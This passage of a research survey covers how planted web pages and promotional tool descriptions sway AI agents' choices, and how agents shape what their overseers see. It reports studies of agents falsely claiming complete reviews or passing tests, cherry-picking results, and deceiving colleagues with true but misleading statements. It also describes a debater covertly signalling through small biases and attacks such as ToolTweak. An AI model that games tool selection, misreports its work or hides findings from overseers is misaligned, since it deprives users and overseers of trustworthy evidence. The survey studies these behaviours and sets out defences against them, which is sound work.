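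The models differed in how much weight they gave the measure. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned it in every report but chose the promoted product in only 2.5% to 7.5% of runs. Qwen3.8-Flash chose the product in 22.5% of runs when there were more ordinary pages and in 47.5% when there were fewer.

Agents searched for the invented measure by name in 72% to 88% of runs. Yet this wasn't essential, because the pages reporting the product's lead often appeared in the first round of results. The planted evidence can therefore succeed without redirecting the search, which limits what any defence of the research plan can do. Luo and colleagues tried four defences on two of the models, with these results averaged over both amounts of ordinary coverage:

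| Defence | Promoted product chosen | Best product chosen | Best product chosen, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Remove pages containing instructions to AI | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Drop follow-up queries unlike the original question | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Tell the agent to cross-check its sources | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% |
| Mark evidence that traces back to one site | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% |

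The first defence used about 69% more tokens and found nothing, because the pages contained no instructions. The second, Luo and colleagues' version of anchoring, discards queries whose wording is too far from the user's question. It removed only 39% of the queries about the invented measure, along with 9% of normal ones. Pan and colleagues' version may still work, because it reminds the model of the question and lets it write a better query.

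Telling agents to cross-check worked best against the attack, but mainly because they more often refused to choose, making no choice in 22.5% of runs under attack and 12.5% of runs without one. If a right choice scores 1, no choice 0 and a wrong choice −1, then on these figures the instruction raises the average score only when an attacker has planted pages for more than about 63% of the questions. If a wrong choice scores −5, the threshold falls to about 22%. A shopper comparing batteries would probably do better without the instruction, while someone choosing a medical device might want it.

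The fourth defence records when an agent searched for an idea because it learned of it from a single site. Pages found in that search will discuss the idea, so the agent should not count them as independent support for its importance. The defence caused no loss when there was no attack. But when the attacker introduced the measure on two sites, the defence reduced the promoted product's share only from 18.8% to 17.5%, because it counts websites and does not detect that the same person controls both.

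## How tool descriptions sway the choice of tool

An agent that searches for hotels has to choose a search tool before it sees any hotels, and it may have many to choose from. Li, Qiao and Gao used records of 367,174 tools from five public marketplaces in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026). After removing duplicates, they found 639 records of tools for looking up the weather and 288 for sending email. The agent can't inspect the program behind a tool, so most of its evidence about the tool comes from the provider, who may earn money from every call.

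### From a library to one tool

Tool descriptions take up space in the text that a model has to read. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a system in which 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens before the agent had read a single request. Agents with large libraries therefore often choose in two steps, which Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, set out:

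1. A program called a retriever converts the request and every tool's description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It keeps the few descriptions closest to the request.
2. The language model reads this shortlist and picks a tool.

A long shortlist of tools can confuse the model, while a short one may leave out the right tool. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time when the length of the shortlist varied with the request, and 87.1% when it always saw five tools. Neither shortlisting tools nor picking one from the list involves measuring how well the tools work.

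### Praise between equals

As in the tests of source preference, isolating the effect of wording requires options that are equally good. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, gave models two identical tools, edited the description of one, and balanced their order. One added sentence called the tool the most effective for its purpose and said that agents should call it whenever possible. With that sentence, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the edited tool more than seven times as often as the unedited one. A combination of edits raised this to more than ten times. The added sentence contains an instruction as well as praise, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of praise alone.

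*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used real tools from a commercial marketplace, with five alternatives for each of ten tasks. A language model rewrote one tool's name and description, then revised them based on how often an agent chose the tool in 100 requests. After ten rounds, the researchers kept the best version. They targeted every tool in turn, so the average share before the attack had to be about 20%. Afterwards, the average ranged from 34% with Llama 3.1 to 82% with DeepSeek. Keeping the best of ten rounds slightly exaggerates the gains, but by far too little to explain the increase with DeepSeek.

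A provider can succeed with a simpler method. The researchers also added a few fixed boasts, including that OpenAI and over 100,000 users trusted the tool. These worked better than ToolTweak on five of the six models.

Agents also choose unevenly when nobody is trying to influence them. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, measured this for groups of five interchangeable tools:

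bias = ½ × Σᵢ |pᵢ − 1/5|

Here pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i. The bias is 0 if the agent uses all five equally and 0.8 if it always uses the same one. Seven models averaged between 0.25 and 0.37, so 25% to 37% of calls would have to go to other tools to even out the shares. The best predictor of a tool's share was how closely its description matched the request. Familiarity mattered too. When the researchers trained a small model on text full of one tool's details, that tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%.

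If the tools are equally good, rival providers lose business, but the traveller gets the same weather forecast. These preferences harm the user only if a description can also lead the agent to choose a worse tool.

### Has the effect shrunk?

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested both kinds of choice on GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, using praise with no factual content, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". When the tools were equal, four such phrases raised the praised tool's share of choices from 53% to 96% for nano and from 47% to 90% for mini. A checkable specification, such as the forecast's resolution, raised a tool's share no more than a single superlative did.

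Wang also retested the sentence from the 2025 experiment. It raised the tool's share by 49 percentage points for nano and 38 for mini. A gain of 38 points from an even split means the agent picks the tool about seven times as often as its twin. The effect has therefore not shrunk in these two small models.

Praise could also lead models to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. The table shows how often each model chose the inadequate tool, first without praise and then with all four phrases. Each figure comes from about 40 trials, and mini did only two of these tasks.

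| Task | Limits of the two tools | Nano | Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store a 300 MB file | 5 MB or 2 GB | 50% → 80% | not tested |
| Find 15 web sources | 5 or 20 results | 8% → 68% | 0% → 43% |
| Invite 40 people to a meeting | 5 or 100 people | 5% → 35% | 0% → 0% |
| Email 120 people | 3 or 500 people | 0% → 20% | not tested |

Praise never led either model to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. The models could evidently reject an unsuitable tool, but they sometimes failed when doing so required comparing numbers.

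Some larger models resist better. In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) planted decoys among an agent's real tools. Asked to convert five miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called a decoy with an inflated description instead of the ordinary converter. It called decoys of this kind in 58% of the tasks where they appeared. Across six kinds of decoy, an average of 31% of GPT-4.1's calls per task went to decoys, compared with 18% for GPT-5.2 and 1% for Claude Opus 4.8. Some models have become less susceptible, but neither study repeats the 2025 sentence on a large current model, so the size of the change is unclear.

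Besides praise, the order of the tools and the names of their fields can affect which one a model chooses. Li and colleagues tested five models from 2026, with extended reasoning off or at its minimum. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, every model chose the first one listed at least 92% of the time. Renaming an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id" reduced that tool's share of choices to between 1% and 10%, perhaps because the model had an address but no ID. But when a request included sending a copy to a second person and only one tool could do that, all five models chose that tool every time. A clear requirement can therefore override list order, although nano's failures show that a numerical requirement doesn't always override praise.

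### Getting through both steps

An attacker's tool has to reach the shortlist before the model can choose it. Shi and colleagues wrote descriptions in two parts, one to match likely requests and the other to persuade the model to choose the tool. They developed these on a stand-in system, without access to the target agent or its library. In one set of tests, the tool reached every shortlist and GPT-4o chose it 96% of the time. *ToolFlood* (2026) describes an attack that fills the shortlist and crowds out the legitimate tools. Even a model that ignores praise is vulnerable to this attack, because it never sees the better options.

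These attacks assume that the tool is already in the library, but *MalTool* (2026) points out that users must first install it. An agent limited to twenty tools that a company has approved is therefore much less exposed than one that searches an open marketplace. However, a provider may be able to change a tool's description after the company approves it.

### Rewriting, filtering and choosing at random

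Sneh and colleagues tested a defence in which the agent's model rewrites every tool description in neutral language before choosing. The table shows how often agents chose the promoted tool, where 20% would be an equal share. In the last column, the attacker developed the description against an agent that already used this defence.

| Model | Fixed boasts | Fixed boasts, rewritten | ToolTweak | ToolTweak, rewritten | ToolTweak adapted to rewriting |
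|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 69% | 30% | 82% | 49% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 56% | 21% | 49% | 30% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% | 38% | 74% | 63% | 68% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 89% | 23% | 51% | 33% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 | 38% | 20% | 34% | 27% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 61% | 33% | 46% | 34% | 47% |

Rewriting tool descriptions in neutral language removed much of the effect of simple boasts but less of the effect of ToolTweak. ToolTweak also changes the tool's name, which this defence leaves alone. It also disguises bias as factual claims, and a neutral rewrite can preserve these even if they are false.

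A marketplace could instead list each tool's limits in standard fields and hide the sales text from the agent. In Wang's tests with numerical limits, this raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88% when the inadequate tool's original listing contained praise. Someone would still have to check that the fields were accurate. Warning agents that some tools were commercial partners changed the behaviour of only one of five models.

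Removing sales text from tool descriptions also removes providers' incentive to write it. If only one of two providers praises its tool, it can get as much as 96% of nano's calls. If both do, they are back to half each, but a provider that stopped on its own would lose calls to the other.

Filters that look for odd wording do worse. As with planted web pages, manipulated tool descriptions were on average *more* predictable than ordinary ones, and Sneh and colleagues found no useful cut-off for separating the two. A filter that Shi and colleagues tested missed 86% of one type of malicious description. According to *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026), existing filters classify even conspicuous attacks correctly only 73% of the time on average. The attacks in *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) are meant to produce descriptions that nobody can tell from honest ones. If they succeed, no filter that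 checks only the wording can catch them.

Blankenstein and colleagues have a small model list the tools that can do the job, then pick one at random. The list almost never included an unsuitable tool, though it left out about 11% of the suitable ones. Random choice means that praise in a tool's description has no effect once the tool is on the list, but it also means that a reliable tool is picked no more often than a barely adequate one. A provider could also get its tool picked more often by registering it several times.

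### When a trial run repays its cost

Measured performance avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on what the provider writes. But measuring it requires a trial, which takes time and money. An agent can use the value of information to decide when a trial is worthwhile.

Suppose an agent has a tool that gives correct answers 80% of the time, and finds another tool that is highly praised. The agent assigns a 30% chance that the new tool is right 95% of the time and a 70% chance that it is right only half the time. The new tool's expected accuracy is 63.5%, so without testing it, the agent should keep its current tool.

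The agent could try the rival on questions with known answers. One question is worthless, because a correct answer raises the rival's expected accuracy only to 70%, and the agent would still keep its current tool. Three correct answers in a row would raise it to 84%, enough to switch. With ten questions, the agent should switch if the rival gets at least nine right. On average, this trial adds 3.9 percentage points to the agent's accuracy on each later task. It is worth running if

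number of later tasks × value of a correct answer × 0.039 > cost of the trial

At one cent per call, the trial costs ten cents. It pays for itself after three tasks if a correct answer is worth a dollar, and after 26 if a correct answer is worth ten cents. An agent with a single question to answer should usually skip the trial. A marketplace could run it once and publish the result for every agent, which would make even an expensive test worthwhile. Download counts are a poor substitute because praise also increases them.

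The tool must not be able to recognise the test, or its provider could make it perform well only when tested. A trial also shows only what the tool returns, not whether it is secretly copying the user's data.

An agent can test a tool by using it in ordinary work, if it notices when the tool fails. After calling one of Anand and Chattaraj's decoy tools, Claude Opus 4.8 went on to call a correct tool in 9 of 11 tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 18% of 162 tasks.

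### When the tool is a search engine

A search tool that leaves out a hotel still returns a list that looks complete, whereas a failed email may produce an error message. The choice of search tool therefore limits what the agent can find. If the best hotel for the traveller has a 60% chance of being in a tool's database, the agent's chance of finding it with that tool can't exceed 60%, however many queries it writes and however carefully it reads the results. Using a second tool with an independent 60% chance as well raises the limit to 84%.

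Sales text can influence this choice too. In a preliminary test, Wang offered models two search tools with descriptions taken from live marketplaces. GPT-5.4-mini chose Brave Search over DuckDuckGo 97.5% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 72.5% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose each equally often. The tools also differed in brand and function, so the wording may not have caused these preferences.

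The provider of a search tool decides what the tool returns, as the simulated attacker did in the POTEMKIN experiments, whereas someone who plants a web page depends on a search engine to return it. A provider can gain this control over an agent's search results by writing a tool description that agents prefer.

An overseer can't tell from the agent's log what another search engine would have returned. For an important question, the agent can send the same query to a second tool and look for what the first one missed. In the hotel example, where the right room is worth 100 points, raising the chance of finding it from 60% to 84% is worth up to 24 points, far more than the 5 points deducted earlier for consulting a site. But if both tools use the same index, the second search adds nothing.

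## When the agent selects what its overseer sees

Website owners and tool providers can influence only part of what an agent reads, but the agent writes its whole report and usually chose the searches and tests behind it. An overseer who asks whether a program works may receive the results of tests that the agent wrote and the agent's summary of its own log. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, warns that the risk is greatest when the process that benefits from a conclusion also produces or selects the evidence for it. If a coding agent repairs a flaw and then writes the tests for the repair, passing those tests shows only that the repair handles the cases the agent thought to test.

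*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with their logs in 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven, but this figure mostly reflects how short the reports were. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Because the method matches each claim to at most one action, even a completely candid report of that length could be matched to only 7% of the actions.

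Other results are more worrying. About a third of the claims concerned outcomes, which an overseer often can't confirm from a log. One agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files, not run them. When agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work they had done. Reports were nearly as complete in sessions where developers later changed the agent's code as in other sessions, so an overseer can't rely on an incomplete report as a warning.

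### A safety review without a false sentence

Suppose a manufacturer asks an agent whether new software for an insulin pump is safe to release. The software has a fault that can cause an overdose when the glucose sensor loses its signal. The agent favours release, perhaps because its training rewarded reviews that ended in release. It has at least four ways to mislead the manufacturer.

| What the agent does | A true sentence for its report | Where the evidence of the fault is |
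|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a finding. It runs twelve simulations, and the one with a lost signal fails. | "Eleven simulations delivered the correct dose." | In the log |
| Chooses easy tests. It runs twelve simulations, all with a steady signal. | "All twelve simulations delivered the correct dose." | Nowhere, because nobody has run the test |
| Never looks. It doesn't open a folder of complaints from trial patients. | "I found no complaints about overdoses." | In the unopened folder |
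| Buries the finding. It reports 400 results in the order it obtained them. | "Result 263: dose above limit after signal loss." | In the report |

A complete log reveals the omitted simulation but not a danger that easy tests miss. Suppose 10% of such updates have a dangerous fault. If the twelve simulations together would catch 90% of these faults, passing all of them lowers the chance of a fault to 1.1%. If they would catch only 5%, passing lowers it only to 9.5%. An overseer who mistakes the easy tests for thorough ones will be far too confident in the update, even though the agent has reported every result.

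### What researchers have observed

The best evidence concerns agents that don't read files they were asked to review. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a release check for a payments service. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted within the models' reading limits, and the researchers counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line unique to it.

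Researchers planted defects in the files that agents were meant to review. Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Only the runs where it didn't mention the gap fit the pattern of misleading without saying anything false.

| Coverage and report | Planted defects missed |
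|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and disclosed it | 76.8% |

The agents that disclosed a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete. The table combines tasks of different difficulty, which explains some of the differences. For example, agents disclosed gaps more often when reviewing mathematical proofs, where defects were harder to find.

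Researchers have also seen agents select favourable results. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), agents in the InnovationEval study trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and disclosed this only in passing or not at all. Removing the selection that went beyond the task's rules left little of the claimed improvement. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compared two training methods by trying one setting of the first and 167 of the second, then recommended the second for its higher score. The scores were real, but the second method had far more chances to do well.

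Agents leave conspicuous damage out of their reports less often. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) examined 739 trials in which agents had damaged a database. In 123 of them, the agent wrote no report, nearly always because it ran out of turns. Of the 616 reports agents wrote, at least 26 (4.2%) missed or denied the damage. The true number may be higher, because a report passed the automatic check if it merely contained the name of something the agent had changed.

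Leaving something out can even make a report better. For *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), experts read 32 reports from runs in which the agent's analysis had gone wrong at a point where it should have held back. Only 17 reports asserted conclusions the benchmark forbade. An overseer therefore shouldn't treat every difference between a log and a report as deception.

None of these studies shows an agent burying a finding on purpose, or selecting evidence to advance a hidden aim of its own. Both remain theoretical threats. Training that rewards convincing reports could produce the observed behaviour without any such aim. Smyth and colleagues propose this explanation but didn't test it. They note that OpenAI has attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful.

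### Honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task

Agents select evidence to advance their users' aims. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated an office in which employees' agents divide up work on Slack. Alice and Carol have each told a colleague in private that they won't work with Bob, who has harassed them. One of them has to share a task with him, and the other can work with Dan. Their agents read the private messages, and Dan's agent keeps asking anyone who refuses a task what the real obstacle is.

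An agent in this position can't give the true reason, keep that reason private and get the task assigned to Dan all at once. It can stay honest by declining to explain, which may leave the work unassigned, or by accepting Bob for the task.

Under the ordinary instruction not to reveal private matters, 135 of 140 agents sought the task with Dan. Of these, 41 made false claims. Another 66 misdirected their colleagues using only true statements, presenting some other consideration as the reason. For example, an agent might mention that Alice has little experience of the task with Dan and could learn from it. The remaining 28 didn't deceive anyone. The table shows how the results for all 140 agents changed with the instruction.

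| Confidentiality instruction | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Made false claims | Misdirected with true statements | Sought Dan's task without deceiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| Ordinary | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Strong | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

The instructions protected the secret, but more agents deceived their colleagues. Adding an instruction never to lie did not clearly change the number of false claims. Deception seldom got the work assigned. Only 16 of the 70 runs under the ordinary instruction ended with both tasks properly staffed.

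These results all come from one scenario designed to create a conflict, so the rates don't predict how often agents deceive in ordinary work. The agents also misled their users' colleagues rather than the users themselves, though a user who gets the outcome she wanted has little reason to ask how her agent got it.

### Deliberate omission or poor search?

If the log shows that the agent saw the failed simulation, poor search can't explain why the report omits it. The agent might still have forgotten it or judged it unimportant. A better test is to remove the agent's motive for hiding it and see whether the agent still leaves it out.

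In a further experiment by Taraz and colleagues, a coworker invited Alice to a meeting at four o'clock, the only time Bob was free. In 8 of 10 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's agent cited the meeting as a fixed commitment that kept Alice from working with Bob. In control runs where Alice had no objection to Bob, agents usually asked to move the meeting. The agents could evidently tell that the meeting was movable, so the excuse was probably not a misunderstanding.

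An overseer can also look for a pattern over many reports. Suppose a careless agent leaves out 20% of important findings whatever they show, while a selective agent leaves out 60% of unfavourable findings, those that count against release. The overseer starts with a 5% suspicion that her agent is selective. If one unfavourable finding is missing from a report, her suspicion rises to 14%. If instead she finds ten unfavourable findings in the logs and six are missing from the reports, it rises to 71%. She should check favourable findings as well, because an agent that leaves out 60% of all findings is careless rather than selective.

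Searches the agent never made are much harder to interpret. An agent that didn't think of testing for a lost signal and an agent that avoided the test can leave identical logs. The agent's written reasoning sometimes helps. Of the 41 agents that made false claims about Alice's or Carol's work, 20 had first acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. The other 21 had read the contradicting fact but made no such acknowledgment. An overseer also may not see the full reasoning. Removing the motive works only if the overseer has guessed what it is.

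The difference affects what she should do next, because a second run may turn up what a careless agent missed but will probably leave the same gap if the agent was selective.

### Missing what is in plain view

A reviewer can also miss a problem when nothing is hidden. Sun and colleagues tested AI models as reviewers of other agents' work, using three sets of 100 software projects or sessions. In the first set, the researchers deleted requirements from each project's documents, and the reviewer had to notice which behaviour was now unspecified. In the second, they changed the program's behaviour in ways its existing tests didn't catch. The third set used real coding sessions, and the reviewer had to find the decision that the user later objected to.

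The researchers traced each miss by three of the reviewers to its cause. The text the reviewer received already contained the relevant evidence in 69% to 81% of the misses in the two sets of projects, and in every miss in the real sessions. Giving these reviewers access to more records would have prevented few of their mistakes.

This doesn't remove the worry about hidden evidence, because the researchers built the test from cases where the evidence existed. For the real sessions, they kept only decisions that the record could support and gave the reviewer that record, so the 100% largely reflects the design. If an agent never ran a simulation, its reviewer can't see the result. The results also make burying evidence more worrying, since an agent may not need to hide a finding that its reviewer will overlook. On the real sessions, three reviewers cited at least one of the right pieces of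 evidence for 67% of the records in the shortest third, but for 42% of those in the longest third. Human reviewers might do better or worse.

Sun and colleagues also built a program that sorts the record into what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it responded, with links to the original text. In a separate test, reviewers judged whether a session contained a decision the user should hear about.

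| Reviewer | Correct alarms, raw record | False alarms, raw record | Correct alarms, sorted record | False alarms, sorted record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

Each percentage is based on 50 sessions. Sorting the record made GLM-5.3's alarms much more informative, though the model still missed nearly half of the decisions. Luna raised alarms so often that they gave the user almost no information.

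### Advice that ends a search

An overseer can make up for gaps in an agent's report by investigating for herself, but reading the report may convince her not to. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows that this can make decisions worse even when the advice is true and the person is perfectly rational.

In the paper's example, a clinician is deciding whether to treat a patient. The patient has a 30% chance of a mild condition, for which treatment is worth 1, a 60% chance of a condition that treatment makes worse, for which it is worth −3, and a 10% chance of a severe condition, for which it is worth 3. Not treating is worth 0. The clinician can investigate first, which takes more effort the more she reduces her uncertainty. Before she investigates, an AI system can tell her whether the patient has the severe condition.

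| | No advice | AI advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the decision | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of her investigation | 0.244 | 0 |
| Net value | 0.120 | 0.300 |

If the AI system rules out the severe condition, the harmful condition is twice as likely as the mild one. Investigating further is then no longer worth the clinician's effort, so she doesn't treat, and patients with the mild condition go without help. The average value of her decisions falls by 17.6%, but her own net value rises because she has saved the effort. Whether the advice did harm depends on whose interests count, since it leaves the clinician better off and her patients worse off.

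Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are only two possibilities, such as "safe" and "unsafe". Their proof assumes the overseer knows how the advice comes about, as Good's theorem does for free evidence. But an overseer who trusts a selective agent doesn't know this. A misaligned agent could also offer true advice that resolves just enough of her uncertainty to stop her from looking further. She can protect herself by deciding what to check before she reads the recommendation.

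### When showing less helps

Some information makes people's decisions worse, so an honest assistant may do well to withhold it. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, calculate when to show a person a prediction from an AI model. For a case x,

value of showing = P(error without the prediction | x) − P(error with it | x)

The best rule is to show the prediction whenever this value is positive, starting with the largest values if the person can see only a limited number of predictions. This rule does not always select the hardest cases, because the prediction may not help with a case the person finds hard.

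The researchers estimated these values from earlier experiments in which some people saw the predictions and others didn't. When sorting emails into legitimate and fraudulent, people were right about 79% of the time without predictions and 76% with a prediction for every email. Showing predictions for up to 30% of emails would have raised accuracy to about 81%, but the test had only 200 emails, so the two-point gain over showing no predictions amounts to four emails. For blurry photographs, predictions helped in most cases, and accuracy rose from 77% without predictions to 85% with a prediction for every photograph.

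The researchers then ran two studies with 545 new participants, comparing their rule with letting people choose when to see a prediction. The rule did better for photographs, with 80% accuracy against 77%, but made no clear difference for emails. One reason may be that people followed 96% of the email predictions they had asked for and only 85% of those they hadn't.

The method needs past decisions with known correct answers, which an overseer of novel work seldom has. It also assumes that whoever controls the information wants the person to decide correctly. If a misaligned agent could predict how each item would affect its overseer, it could select the items that led her towards its own aim.

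### Evidence the agent doesn't control

An overseer who can read the raw log can catch findings that the agent left out, and software can do some of the checking. Smyth and colleagues identified unread files from the log alone, without judging anyone's intentions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest displaying the log and the plan beside the report, and marking any claimed outcome that no recorded action verified. This would have flagged the claim that all tests passed when none had run. The agent must not be able to edit the log.

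An overseer can guard against easy tests and missed searches by fixing the tests in advance. The pump's manufacturer could decide, before any agent sees the software, that the tests must include a simulated loss of signal. This protects only against dangers that somebody has foreseen. For other dangers, an overseer can plant some defects and see whether the agent finds them. Agents in Smyth and colleagues' tests reported 83.2% of the planted defects whose evidence they had read in full, and 1.8% of the others. If an overseer planted three defects, then at those rates an agent that read everything would report all three 58% of the time, while one that read the evidence for a random 60% of defects would do so 13% of the time. Finding all three is therefore moderate evidence of a thorough review.

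Adding more agents of the same kind is less reliable. When Smyth and colleagues required six models to delegate parts of the review to other agents, the models covered more files. But they misled the user in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model.

Individual claims are easier to check when a report ties them to sources. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) found that structured reports built from the log were more faithful and complete than reports a language model wrote freely. A link can confirm that a simulation delivered the correct dose, but not which simulations are missing, so Dykstra also wants a visible list of what remains unknown. In the pump review, a line stating that nobody had tested a lost signal would be more useful than twelve links to successful simulations.

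### Debate between AI systems

In AI debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a less capable judge. If one leaves out the failed simulation, the other may mention it. Like any competing sender, though, it will do so only if it can find the evidence and gains by revealing it.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can pursue a hidden aim even when the debate is honest and reaches the right verdict. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is, while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance was to blame. Its opponent may have no grounds for objecting, because the evidence is true and the bridge is unsafe. Similarly, if several Lisbon hotels meet the traveller's requirements, an agent can always recommend the one owned by a particular chain and still give a correct answer.

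They prove a version of this for a formal kind of debate about a long computation. At each step, one debater reports a probability, and the other can challenge it if it seems wrong. The judge checks only the challenged step. The first debater can signal whether some unrelated hypothesis is true by shifting all its reports slightly up or slightly down. If the shift is Δ and there are T steps, the information it conveys is at least proportional to

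h × min(1, Δ²T)

where h is the initial uncertainty about the hypothesis, in bits. A small enough shift barely affects the debater's chance of winning.

The leak in this proof is slow. In the formal protocol, a shift must be smaller than 1/2,400 to be guaranteed safe, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after more than 5.7 million steps. The theorem also measures only how much the debater reveals about the hypothesis, not whether the debater can make the judge believe something false. Debaters who use ordinary language have far more freedom, since they can select and arrange many true facts as they like, but the theorem doesn't measure how much they could achieve that way.

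Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a run of reports as well as a single one. Random errors tend to cancel when averaged, while a steady shift in one direction doesn't. Over a run of 100 steps, the judge can detect a steady shift about a tenth the size of one detectable in a single step. An unbiased debater still wins at least 60% of the time when the true answer favours it, while a debater whose shift is large enough to detect wins at most one debate in 150. The check requires more work from the judge and detects only persistent shifts.

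It also requires a correct probability to compare each report with, which an argument about the bridge doesn't provide. To notice that a debater kept steering the evidence towards maintenance, the judge would need to know what a neutral selection looked like.
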